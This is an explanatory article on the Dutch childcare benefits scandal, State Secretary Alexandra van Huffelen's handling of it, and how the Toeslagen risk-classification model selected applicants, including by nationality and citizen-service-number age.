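# Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and discriminatory government algorithms

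## The childcare benefits scandal and van Huffelen's responsibilities

Alexandra van Huffelen is a Dutch politician of the liberal party Democrats 66 (D66) who held two junior ministerial posts between January 2020 and July 2024. In her first post, at the Ministry of Finance, she had to repair the damage of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch authorities made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often thousands of euros at a time, over small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. In her second post, she was responsible for digitalisation and promoted a public register of government algorithms, a supervisor for them and human rights assessments.

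A self-learning risk-classification model links van Huffelen's two jobs. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Tax Administration, had used it to select applications for checking, partly by nationality. It is hard to determine how far the scandal was about that model.

### How childcare benefit worked

Childcare benefit dates from 2005. The state contributes to the cost of childcare and the parent pays the rest, the "own contribution". Toeslagen pays the benefit in advance, based on an estimate of the year's income and childcare costs, and adjusts the amount once it has the real figures. Parents who earned more than they expected have to pay some of it back. Income is still the main cause of reclaims across the Dutch benefits, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), and the ministry planned a 2026 trial in which people could choose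 a smaller advance to lower the risk. Childcare benefit falls as income rises, so the poorest parents generally receive the largest advances and face the largest possible reclaims.

Until late 2019, if an official found that a parent had left part of their own contribution unpaid or that a signature was missing, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, regardless of the size of the error. The parent had usually spent all of it on childcare already. The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath about the scandal (the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag) described this as an "all-or-nothing" approach in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020).

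In a hypothetical case, a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €9,600, and the parent owes the other €2,400 but pays €200 too little. A proportional correction, based on the costs the parent did pay, would lower the benefit by €160. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent would have had to repay the full €9,600.

The law did not require this all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the state's own lawyer whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had paid no own contribution. He advised that Toeslagen could set a lower amount, that each case needed individual assessment and that a proportional award was possible. He considered the strict reading arguable. Toeslagen chose the strict reading and sought confirmation in court, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, let it stand. Officials then took the rulings as proof that they had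 no other option. The law also had no hardship clause. The Council of State's advisory division had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet declined, arguing that an office making so many payments had to run like a machine. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportional reclaims on 25 December.

### CAF, the model, FSV and the fraud label

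A reclaim began when an official examined a file, which could reach the official by several routes. Van Huffelen distinguished these routes in a letter to parliament of 8 December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

Some parents came under investigation because of their childcare provider. In the spring of 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. That summer, the Tax Administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), an anti-fraud team, to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. When CAF suspected a childcare provider, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of all its customers at once and then check each of them extremely strictly. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that 80 per cent of these parents were at fault and 20 per cent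 were not. The parliamentary committee found no figures to support this assumption. In the case known as CAF 11, Toeslagen treated parents this way even though the investigation had found no fraud by the provider. CAF identified the parents through database queries, not the risk-classification model.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ranked individual new applications and changes to existing ones by their likelihood of error, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones as far as capacity allowed. An official always decided on the benefit but applied the strict reading of the law, so a high score exposed a parent to having to repay a large sum over a small fault. The reviews were also under financial pressure, because from 2013 Toeslagen received €25 million for extra supervision and had to earn it back every year by paying out less benefit in error.

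FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was a register of people about whom the Tax Administration had received fraud signals. At Toeslagen, an employee of the fraud desk chose by hand which signals to enter. The fraud team also put about half of the registered people on a watch list, and for a long time afterwards every application or change those people submitted was reviewed manually. The ministry could not explain why some people were put on the list and others were not. In April 2022 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined the Tax Administration €3.7 million for its unlawful use of FSV.

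The label "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*) applied at a later stage, when a parent could not repay. The Tax Administration ordinarily agreed a personal payment plan based on the parent's means and stopped actively collecting any remaining debt after two years. But a parent with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €400 a month in the example above. Those who fell behind risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home, and debt counsellors could turn them away.

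Officials applied this label freely. A memo of February 2016 proposed giving it, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The outcome of the proposal was still unknown when the committee reported. Van Huffelen told parliament in 2020 that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the label between 2012 and 2019. Some months later she told parliament that, judging by a sample, 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by current standards. That percentage includes cases in which officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so it is better evidence of their carelessness than of how many of the accused were honest.

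The systems were connected in some ways. Toeslagen trained the first version of the model in 2013 on cases from FSV's predecessor, and a parent on the watch list could end up with a reclaim and then with the label. But FSV and the model were not automatically linked, and selection by the model did not in itself lead to an entry in FSV or to the label. The main source for this last point is the 2021 letter from the ministry, which ran the systems. The parliamentary committee's work provides an independent check on CAF and the label, but little on FSV or the model, because parliament had left blacklists and risk profiles out of the committee's assignment.

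### From the first warnings to the cabinet's resignation

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Tax Administration, studied a childcare benefit file and concluded in a memo that the government had stopped parents' payments on incorrect legal grounds. In a speech published by Rijksoverheid, the central government's website, she recalled that the logical step was to write to the parents, apologise and pay them reasonable compensation. Her memo was shelved for a long time. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case. Within a month State Secretary Eric Wiebes assured parliament that there was no sign of needless harm to parents. He later testified under oath that this answer was idiotic.

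Two investigative journalists and several members of parliament kept asking questions. On 14 November 2019, an official advisory committee concluded that Toeslagen had shown "institutional bias" against the CAF 11 parents. Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor, resigned the following month. Further reports in March 2020 established that the problems extended well beyond CAF 11.

The parliamentary committee held its hearings in November 2020 and presented *Ongekend onrecht* on 17 December. It concluded that the Tax Administration, the legislature and the administrative courts had all played a part in violating basic principles of the rule of law. On 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte sent parliament the cabinet's response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and the cabinet resigned the same day. Rutte and his colleagues stayed on as caretakers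 and defended themselves in that capacity in the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*.

The findings that preceded the cabinet's fall therefore concerned reclaims, the treatment of parents as groups and the label. The committee discussed the risk-classification model briefly, citing the AP's finding of discrimination. This complicates any account that traces Dutch algorithm policy back to the resignation.

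### Van Huffelen's two posts

Much of this had already happened when van Huffelen took office. The Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, where she had been a member, lists her first post as State Secretary for Finance, responsible for benefits and customs, from 29 January 2020 to 10 January 2022. The cabinet had divided Snel's old job between two people. In *Brief van de minister van Financiën*, Hoekstra (2020) assigned Toeslagen and Customs to her, and taxation and the fiscal investigation service FIOD to Hans Vijlbrief. A different ministry, Social Affairs and Employment, set the conditions for childcare benefit and how it was calculated.

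Van Huffelen was responsible for Toeslagen, the office that had harmed the parents, but not for taxes or the rules of the benefit. Toeslagen had stopped using the model about two months before she arrived, and the all-or-nothing approach had ended five weeks before she arrived. Her job was to account to parliament for both, compensate the victims, and decide what to disclose and what would come next.

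On 10 January 2022 she became State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation at the Ministry of the Interior, and she held the post until the next cabinet took office on 2 July 2024. The Ministry of Finance remained responsible for Toeslagen, the office where the scandal had begun, and for compensating parents. In her new post, she influenced government algorithms through general policy for public bodies and had no day-to-day control of Toeslagen.

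### The recovery operation

The magazine LINDA. reported that van Huffelen's tasks on her appointment in 2020 were to compensate the parents, find out how many victims there were and start reforming the benefits system. Compensation was slow. On 22 December 2020, five days after *Ongekend onrecht* was published, she announced that all affected parents would receive €30,000 within four months. Parents who had lost less could keep the difference, and those who had lost more could still claim the rest. Reporting the announcement, the Dutch tax information service Nextens wrote that the settlement had so far gone far from smoothly.

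With a flat sum, parents don't have to prove every euro of damage before receiving any money. But at least €30,000 then depends on whether a parent is recognised as a victim, and the recovery organisation has struggled with that decision ever since. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers from the State Secretary dated 18 March 2026, reports that the organisation rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first test and then recognised them after a full assessment. They make up about a third of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025.

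The quick test may have been far too strict, or the ministry may later have recognised too many parents. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and responsible politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims was delayed as a result. Anonymous insiders are weak evidence for such an exact number, though NRC also saw internal emails and memos. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 3 July refers to "possible" overcompensation. If NRC is right, the ministry should not have recognised almost half of the people in the official count. Van Huffelen is only partly responsible for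 this. The lump sum was her policy, but parents could apply until the end of 2023, and the assessments continued for two more years under her successors.

The organisation's record on speed is poor. In February 2026 the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, was told that the organisation had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, five years after the promise of payment within four months. Recognised parents had received €40,400 on average. By then, courts had ordered the organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. There were also 8,703 objections waiting, according to the list from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

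According to the same list, spending up to the end of 2025 totalled about €6.9 billion, of which roughly €1.7 billion was compensation under the lump-sum scheme and the full assessments. The budget for the whole operation was €11.3 billion in March 2026, and by October NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* described it as heading towards €12 billion.

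The State Secretary in that headline is Sandra Palmen, whose memo was shelved in 2017. She wants to complete the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026 she told parliament that a foundation handling claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported. A month later she was expected to miss the deadline, with each year of delay costing about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

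The number of claimants may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the judgment to the State Secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

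## How the risk-classification model worked and whom it selected

Toeslagen received far more applications and changes than its officials could check, and used the risk-classification model to choose which childcare and rent benefit files they would look at. It saw no need to use such a model for the other benefits, because its payment system could test entitlement to those well enough. The fullest description of the model is in a letter that van Huffelen sent to parliament on 26 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

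### The monthly run

Toeslagen ran the model every month before paying out benefits. Its payment system first drew up a draft decision for each recipient, based on the income, household and rent or childcare hours known at the time. Staff loaded these drafts into the model, separately for the two benefits, and added other data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model used several dozen indicators to compare each draft with past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and calculated a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

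The model gave more weight to indicators that better separated correct from incorrect applications. If errors were more common when the childcare was far from home, for instance, the model set a distance threshold, such as 10 kilometres, and gave applications above it a higher score. A small personal contribution from the applicant often added a lot to the score. Other values lowered it. Some indicators were quite technical. One for rent benefit was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round figure suggested that the applicant had not copied it from the contract.

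Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. An employee put the number at 100 a month, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). That number cannot have applied throughout, since officials carried out about 26,000 childcare reviews between 2014 and 2019, or more than 350 a month. Toeslagen skipped high-scoring applications in which nothing had changed, those with an objection pending and those it had checked recently.

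New applicants whom the model selected waited a month, sometimes several, for their first payment. Existing recipients kept receiving their old amount but had to wait for the increase they had requested. The official reviewing the file saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This kept the score from influencing the official's judgement, but the official also could not go straight to the suspicious detail or tell the data analysts that it had an innocent explanation. Officials instead asked for evidence and checked the file against the legal conditions. When papers did not arrive, or Toeslagen failed to record them properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit.

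### Training and retraining

Toeslagen staff built the model in 2013 from indicators they had chosen largely from experience, and kept those that proved predictive. They looked for correlations and did not establish causes, as the Ministerie van Financiën explained in its letter of 8 December 2021. Over the following years they added newly reviewed applications as examples, including those the model itself had selected. The weights and thresholds changed each time.

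Retraining of this kind can carry earlier choices forward. Officials found errors only in the files they reviewed, so the training examples mostly left out errors by people with low scores. Those people therefore kept getting low scores. The first examples came partly from FSV's predecessor, so whoever picked those cases also influenced the first scores. Later examples included reviews of people on the fraud team's watch list. Toeslagen also reviewed some randomly chosen applications, which is the usual remedy, but van Huffelen did not give the number in her letters.

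The label "incorrect" was also a problem because, under the all-or-nothing approach, a file with a small unpaid contribution could serve as an example of an incorrect application. The model therefore estimated how likely an official was to fault a file under the practice of the time, which is a poor measure of how likely the applicant was to be cheating.

Toeslagen evaluated the model while it was in use, but mainly for its technical performance, the handling of cases and the financial yield. Van Huffelen acknowledged that staff had thought too little about the model's output as a whole until late 2019, when an outside committee asked about it.

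### Citizenship and the age of the citizen service number

One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship yes/no". Van Huffelen gave two reasons for it: the Bulgarian gang case broke while staff were developing the model, and staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After an explanation from Toeslagen, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

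The nationality indicator recorded only whether a person had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as a "yes". Anyone without Dutch nationality counted as a "no", which raised the score. On the May 2018 scorecard, which listed the points for each indicator, the two answers were nine points apart. Citizenship alone could not get an application selected, because selection also depended on the other indicators and on how everyone else had scored.

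The nationality indicator lost influence over the years as officials reviewed more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, which shows that retraining can weaken a pattern as well as entrench it. Toeslagen dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, before the legal judgement, because it no longer predicted much.

A second indicator measured how long ago the applicant's citizen service number, the Dutch personal identification number, had become active. According to Toeslagen's own data protection assessment, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. People who grow up in the country usually get the number early in life, while immigrants get it when they register, so its age is a proxy for nationality and migration. The indicator could also affect people whom the citizenship indicator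 treated as Dutch, such as recent immigrants who had been naturalised. Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries, told parliament about the link with nationality in an April 2022 letter (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) and informed the AP.

### The AP's findings and fine

The AP had started its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July, the Tax Administration told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected this in April 2019.

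The AP concluded in its July 2020 report that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It was unlawful because Toeslagen did not need it. Foreign nationals qualify for childcare benefit if they live in the country lawfully, which cannot be determined from a yes/no indicator of Dutch citizenship. Toeslagen could have used an indicator that combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit, which would have shown entitlement more accurately and relied less on nationality.

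For discrimination the AP applied a test with four conditions:

- the two groups are comparable;
- the authority treats them differently;
- the difference puts one group at a disadvantage;
- there is no reasonable and objective justification.

The European Court of Human Rights accepts different treatment by nationality only for "very weighty reasons", and Toeslagen bore the burden of proof. The AP identified the disadvantage as a greater chance of a manual check. It did not have to show that anyone had lost money as a result, so it established that selection was unequal but not how much harm followed.

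The AP did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It also limited its finding to childcare benefit between March 2016 and October 2018. The Tax Administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but there was no documentation of the earlier training for the AP to check.

The fine followed in December 2021. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November, the AP fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million: €1 million for the model's citizenship indicator, €1 million for using nationality in searches for organised fraud, and €750,000 for keeping records of Dutch people's second nationalities. The ordinary maximum was €750,000 per violation, which the AP exceeded for the two discriminatory uses. It also counted the incorrect statements of 2017 against the ministry, which did not dispute the facts or the conclusions.

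### Whom the model selected

The AP had examined the rule, and figures on the outcome came in April 2022 in the ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to de Vries's letter. For each year from 2015 to 2019, the ministry compared the people officials had reviewed after the model selected them with all recipients in one mid-year run. It had no usable data for 2013 and only totals for 2014. From 2014 to 2019 officials carried out about 92,000 reviews of 79,000 people, about 20,000 of whom did not have Dutch nationality. Roughly 66,000 of the reviews concerned rent benefit.

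| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all recipients | Rent: selected | Rent: all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income* | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

*The applicant's income for childcare benefit, the household's for rent benefit.

Toeslagen selected childcare benefit recipients without Dutch nationality at roughly 6.4 times the rate of Dutch recipients. People without Dutch nationality were 21 per cent of those selected and 4 per cent of recipients, a ratio of 5.25. For Dutch nationals the ratio was 0.79/0.96, or about 0.82, and dividing the first ratio by the second gives the relative rate. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere between about 5.5 and 7.5. The same calculation for rent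 benefit gives about 6.

The citizenship indicator alone does not explain this, because the people selected also differed from other recipients in income, household and the age of their number, each of which could raise the score. According to the ministry, nobody can now isolate one indicator's contribution. The weights kept changing, the indicators reinforced or weakened each other, and removing one shifted the others.

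Older figures suggest that removing the citizenship indicator changed little. In November 2019 Toeslagen looked at the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. Of these applicants, 82.3 per cent had a household income below €20,000, against 7.3 per cent of the others; 86.9 per cent were single, against 14 per cent; and 21.2 per cent did not have Dutch nationality, against 4.5 per cent. By then the citizenship indicator had been out of the childcare model for months, yet the disparity in nationality was almost as large as in the figures for the whole period. Other indicators must have been producing it, and the age of the citizen service number is an obvious candidate.

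The ministry's partial explanation is that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits. But the score estimated the chance of an error, not its cost. The size of the benefit explains why a mistake hurt these households most, but explains less convincingly why they ranked highest. Van Huffelen had written in November 2021 that she could not rule out bias in the model.

### Other uses of the scores

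Toeslagen also used the scores outside the monthly reviews. Its screening team, which assessed signs of abuse and helped start CAF investigations, added them to its assessments and could pass them on to CAF staff and the fraud teams. CAF and the model were therefore less separate than van Huffelen had described in December 2021, and de Vries corrected the account in her April letter. Toeslagen also used the scores to help choose addresses for the Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams, an anti-fraud partnership of public bodies, and in its own inquiries into suspected terrorist financing. It kept using the final late-2019 scores for these last two purposes until July 2020, months after the monthly runs had ended.

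De Vries called this worrying and ordered an external investigation. The accountancy firm PwC reported in June 2023 that the use of the model and its scores in the partnerships had not directly led Toeslagen to correct or stop benefits. This finding does not rule out indirect effects, such as a score that made the difference in a decision to investigate. It also does not cover the 92,000 ordinary reviews.

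### How much of the scandal the model caused

In its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the parliamentary inquiry committee on fraud policy and public services found that the model's technology was inadequate, that it lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and that it had no statistical correction for bias. It also found that Toeslagen had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud and had spread unlawfully processed data and scores. The committee concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

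Toeslagen's own *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, published in December 2024, then examined the narrower question of whether officials treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. Employees who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files, split equally between childcare and rent benefit. Half the files came from the model and half from other checks. The files were drawn in equal numbers from six groups. Five were defined by outcome (benefit stopped, cut by at least 45 per cent, cut by less, unchanged or raised), and the sixth consisted of recognised victims of the scandal. The employees recorded what the official had done without judging whether it was right. Two outside professors checked the design and the results.

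The childcare comparison group came from a check that selected applications for their high amounts. Officials treated the two groups much alike. They asked for documents in 448 of the 600 model files and 499 of the 600 comparison files, and telephoned slightly more often about the model files. FSV registrations in the following year were rare in both groups. Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model.

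The comparison failed for rent benefit because the comparison group consisted of people whom an official had already checked and marked for further checks, so Toeslagen often still had their papers. Officials had requested documents in only 12 of those 600 files, compared with 423 of the 600 model files. The researchers realised this afterwards and suggested that the childcare comparison group might also be suitable for rent benefit, because the model files for the two benefits looked so similar. This is a makeshift solution, and rent benefit accounted for more than two thirds of the model's reviews.

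The researchers fixed the number of files for each outcome in advance, so they could not compare how often reviews ended in a cut. An earlier count had found that 60 to 70 per cent of the applications reviewed after selection by the model ended in a lower or stopped benefit, but the study has no equivalent figure for other checks. The researchers also did not compare how often people received the "intent or gross negligence" label, which officials gave after 3,085 of 26,054 childcare reviews, or about 12 per cent. Officials more often marked people for manual review of every later change if the model had selected them, doing so in 233 of 600 childcare files, against 186 in the comparison group. But they rarely asked these people for new evidence afterwards.

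"No harsher than other checks" is also a weak standard, because officials rarely sent the reminder that the law required before Toeslagen could stop a benefit. Among the 100 childcare files from the model in which Toeslagen had stopped the benefit, officials had requested documents in 92, and in 88 of those the applicant had sent none or only some of them. Officials had sent a reminder in 6 of those 88 cases, and in 6 of 53 cases in the comparison group.

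The study and the inquiry committee's criticism are therefore compatible. A person's risk of harm depended on both their chance of selection and their treatment during the review, and Toeslagen's study covers only the review. If officials treated everyone they reviewed equally harshly, a group that the model selected six times as often was still six times as likely to face that treatment.

The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500, or 7 per cent, were also recognised as victims by January 2024. Most of the 80,000, however, were in the model's files for rent benefit, which the recovery operation does not cover. The 5,500 make up roughly one in eight of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025. The true share may be higher because the two counts are almost two years apart, but even doubling it would leave three quarters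 of the victims outside the model's selections. The overlap also does not prove that the model caused the harm in those 5,500 cases, since a parent could also have been caught up in a CAF investigation. In the childcare sample, excluding the group drawn from known victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group, so how a file reached an official seems to have made little difference.

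### The attempt to find out why nationality was included

On 15 January 2025 the member of parliament Stephan van Baarle, supported by Pieter Omtzigt, asked the government to try one last time to reconstruct how the model had come about and why it had included indicators related to nationality or origin. Sandra Palmen, by then State Secretary, and her colleague Tjebbe van Oostenbruggen declined twelve days later in DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025). They wrote that Toeslagen had developed, tested and introduced the model in a hurry, and that little documentation was left. The inquiry committee had demanded everything that still existed and questioned those involved, but the model itself, its input and above all the results of its runs were missing. Palmen and van Oostenbruggen strongly doubted that another investigation would find anything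 new and preferred to put the effort into the present and future.

Van Huffelen gave two reasons for the decision in 2021, the Bulgarian fraud and the experience of staff. The inquiry committee could not reconstruct the decision and so could not test these reasons, which remain the ministry's own explanation.

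## What van Huffelen told parliament about the model, and what replaced it

Van Huffelen acknowledged discrimination at Toeslagen within six months of taking office. She took another sixteen months to explain to parliament how the model had worked, and she or the ministry later had to correct several of her statements.

### The rectification of May 2020

Her first correction concerned income tax, not the Toeslagen model. On 28 April 2020 she sent parliament a progress report saying that staff in the rest of the Tax Administration had screened their risk models and selection rules, removed second nationality from them, and kept first nationality only where the law provided for it. Journalists asked about this passage the next day. On 11 May she and Hans Vijlbrief, the State Secretary responsible for taxation, signed a rectification, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van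 Financiën* (2020).

One rule for checking requests for provisional income tax assessments still used first nationality without an explicit legal basis. Until January 2015 it also used second nationality. The rule combined nationality with four other criteria, such as the size of deductions, and picked out 3,403 requests in 2012, 7,644 in 2013 and 189 in 2014. The central models had stopped using second nationality years before the screening because the population register no longer supplied it. The two State Secretaries also admitted that they did not know about all the searches that individual departments ran.

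They defined ethnic profiling as the use of criteria such as skin colour, nationality or religion in enforcement without objective justification, and condemned it. They did not write that the Tax Administration had engaged in it, although the newspaper Trouw reported that day that it had. They refused to publish the risk models and offered a technical briefing instead.

Members of the Socialist Party (SP) objected that the facts had again come out only after press reports. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), they asked how van Huffelen could say on television that she had known about the 11,000 cases for only a few days, when the Tax Administration had started asking its departments about nationality in November 2019. That inquiry began before she took office and was still incomplete, so it does not prove that she knew earlier. The State Secretaries answered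 on 13 October, five months after the committee submitted the questions.

### The apology and the answers of November 2020

When the AP completed its report on Toeslagen, officials advised van Huffelen to endorse its conclusions. In a note of 16 July, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kabinetsreactie rapport AP* (2020), they warned that the finding of discrimination could lead to calls for measures, and added that parents had not necessarily suffered damage. The next day, in a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, she called the findings very serious and apologised. She wrote that people had faced unequal chances of being checked, but that she did not know how this had affected individual parents.

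In the same letter she reported the AP's view that this was discrimination by nationality and not ethnic profiling, because Toeslagen had not set out to distinguish people by ethnicity or race. That view is hard to reconcile with the definition she had signed in May, under which the unjustified use of nationality in enforcement was ethnic profiling.

Van Huffelen's written answers of 17 November 2020, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), were more reassuring than the ministry's figures warranted. She wrote that the citizenship indicator had given people without Dutch nationality a "slightly greater chance" of a check. The ministry already had the November 2019 count of the highest childcare scores, in which these people were heavily overrepresented. The count does not directly refute her, because it reflects the whole model and the indicator had already been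 removed from the childcare version. But it would have given parliament a much better idea of whom the model selected.

She also argued that selection by the model was not automatically "institutional bias". In some CAF cases officials had stopped the benefit before investigating, but after selection by the model they first asked for evidence. This mattered for compensation because the recovery operation examined each file for such bias.

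At this point she still expected Toeslagen to use the model again. She said it was out of use because staff had not finished the data protection assessment. Once it was back in use, Toeslagen would choose 20 per cent of the files at random. Random selection would not have dealt with the training examples from the all-or-nothing period. According to the same answers, staff had never removed an example from the model.

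The SP asked her to publish the selection criteria. She refused, because applicants could then adapt their answers to avoid a check, and organised groups were known to do so. That objection is reasonable for a model in use, but it became much weaker when she gave up the plan to restart this one. A year later she released the indicators.

She corrected an earlier answer in which the ministry had denied that findings from CAF cases had gone into the model. The reviews of some CAF parents had in fact served as training examples, and staff were still working out how many. She also mentioned that Toeslagen had used the model between 2014 and 2016 to help choose childminding agencies for inspection. Parliament therefore had evidence by late 2020 that the model had been used for more than the monthly selection of applications.

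### Question time on 23 November 2021

An Amnesty International report revived the subject in October 2021. Renske Leijten, a member of parliament for the SP, demanded that the government publish the model, and van Huffelen promised a full response by 26 November. On 23 November, Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that Toeslagen had selected people with low incomes. The Tweede Kamer debated the subject that afternoon in its *Vragenuur* (question hour).

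Leijten wanted the Minister of Finance to answer. The chair suspended the sitting twice to look into this, but the minister did not come, and Leijten refused to debate with van Huffelen. She accused the ministry of having had the facts for two years. On 19 December 2019 it had given the advisory committee on CAF 11, chaired by Piet Hein Donner, figures showing that most of the people with the highest scores had low incomes and were single. Yet the Tax Administration was now saying that income had had little influence.

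The ministry had released these figures around the end of 2020 in response to freedom of information requests, as van Huffelen later pointed out in a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. But it had left members of parliament to find them. Leijten complained that they learned about the model from such requests, journalists and leaks rather than from the ministry. Van Huffelen's own list of the occasions on which she had informed parliament supports this complaint. It has six entries, none between July 2020 and October 2021, and two concern only the timing of her reply. However, the list omits her answers of November 2020.

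Don Ceder of the Christian Union asked why Trouw had received answers before parliament did. Van Huffelen conceded the point and promised to send such answers to parliament at the same time in future.

Farid Azarkan, of the party DENK, had noticed that the ministry had intended to use the model again. He asked why it had taken so long to test whether the model discriminated. Van Huffelen confirmed the plan and said the ministry had since abandoned it. She also said the ministry had stopped the model and started examining it "immediately". Her letter three days later describes a slower process. Toeslagen ended the monthly runs in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. Its management shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the privacy risks had not been properly described. Management approved the data protection assessment in March 2021,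 sixteen months after the last run.

Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party recalled that van Huffelen's predecessor, Menno Snel, had denied the existence of blacklists, discrimination and selection by income, and that all three had turned out to be real. Van Huffelen replied that she had acknowledged discrimination long ago, with shame. Her letter of July 2020 supports this but does not explain the denials about income. Later in the session she said that income was in the model partly because it determines who is entitled to rent benefit and how much they receive.

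Her least accurate answer concerned single parents. Azarkan said the victims were mostly single women with two or three children, and that Toeslagen had selected for this. Van Huffelen said she did not have the impression that the model had taken single parenthood into account, but promised to check. Her letter of 26 November lists "partner or single" among the childcare indicators. She did not mention her earlier answer in the letter, although she did answer Ceder's question about whether the model had used family ties (it had not). She had expressed uncertainty, so there is little reason to suspect deliberate deception. But Leijten had cited the percentage of single people only minutes earlier, from a document the ministry had held since 2019.

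### What the letters released

With the letter of 26 November, van Huffelen released the data protection assessment, a supplement on the new model and more than seventy other documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. She did not release the model itself, saying that the software could not be converted automatically into readable documents or handed over electronically. She also could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had not kept most of these working documents in a central archive. Some of the documents contained proposals that Toeslagen had never carried out.

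Parliament then asked which factors the model had used, when, and how heavily each had counted. On 8 December van Huffelen sent a list of the childcare indicators without weights, in a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. She explained that the model weighed the indicators in combination. Two people registered at an address could be a parent and a child, or two adults without children, which was less usual for someone claiming childcare benefit. The number of registrations therefore meant little without the number of children. This is a good reason for not giving each indicator one fixed weight for the whole period, but a weaker one for giving no weights at all, since the May 2018 scorecard listed the points for each indicator.

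Van Huffelen admitted discrimination where the AP had established it, but was more cautious about the model's other effects. She said vulnerable groups were overrepresented partly because of demography, but did not rule out "a certain bias". She also conceded that staff had thought too little about the model's purpose and output. She said much of the harm came from the overly strict reviews that followed selection.

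In November 2020, van Huffelen announced a search for proxies for nationality. The assessment she published a year later, in a bulk release of documents, pointed to one: the age of the citizen service number. She did not draw attention to it in either of her letters. Her successor, Aukje de Vries, did so in April 2022 in a letter from the Ministry of Finance.

De Vries also corrected the statement of 8 December that CAF investigations had not used the model, after questions from the media led the ministry to look again. The ministry had already corrected one wrong answer about the connection in 2020, its denial that CAF cases had been used as input for the model. De Vries concluded that these other uses might also have exposed the people selected to a greater risk of disproportionate harm, and that Toeslagen should never have used the model in this form.

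### The treatment-choice model

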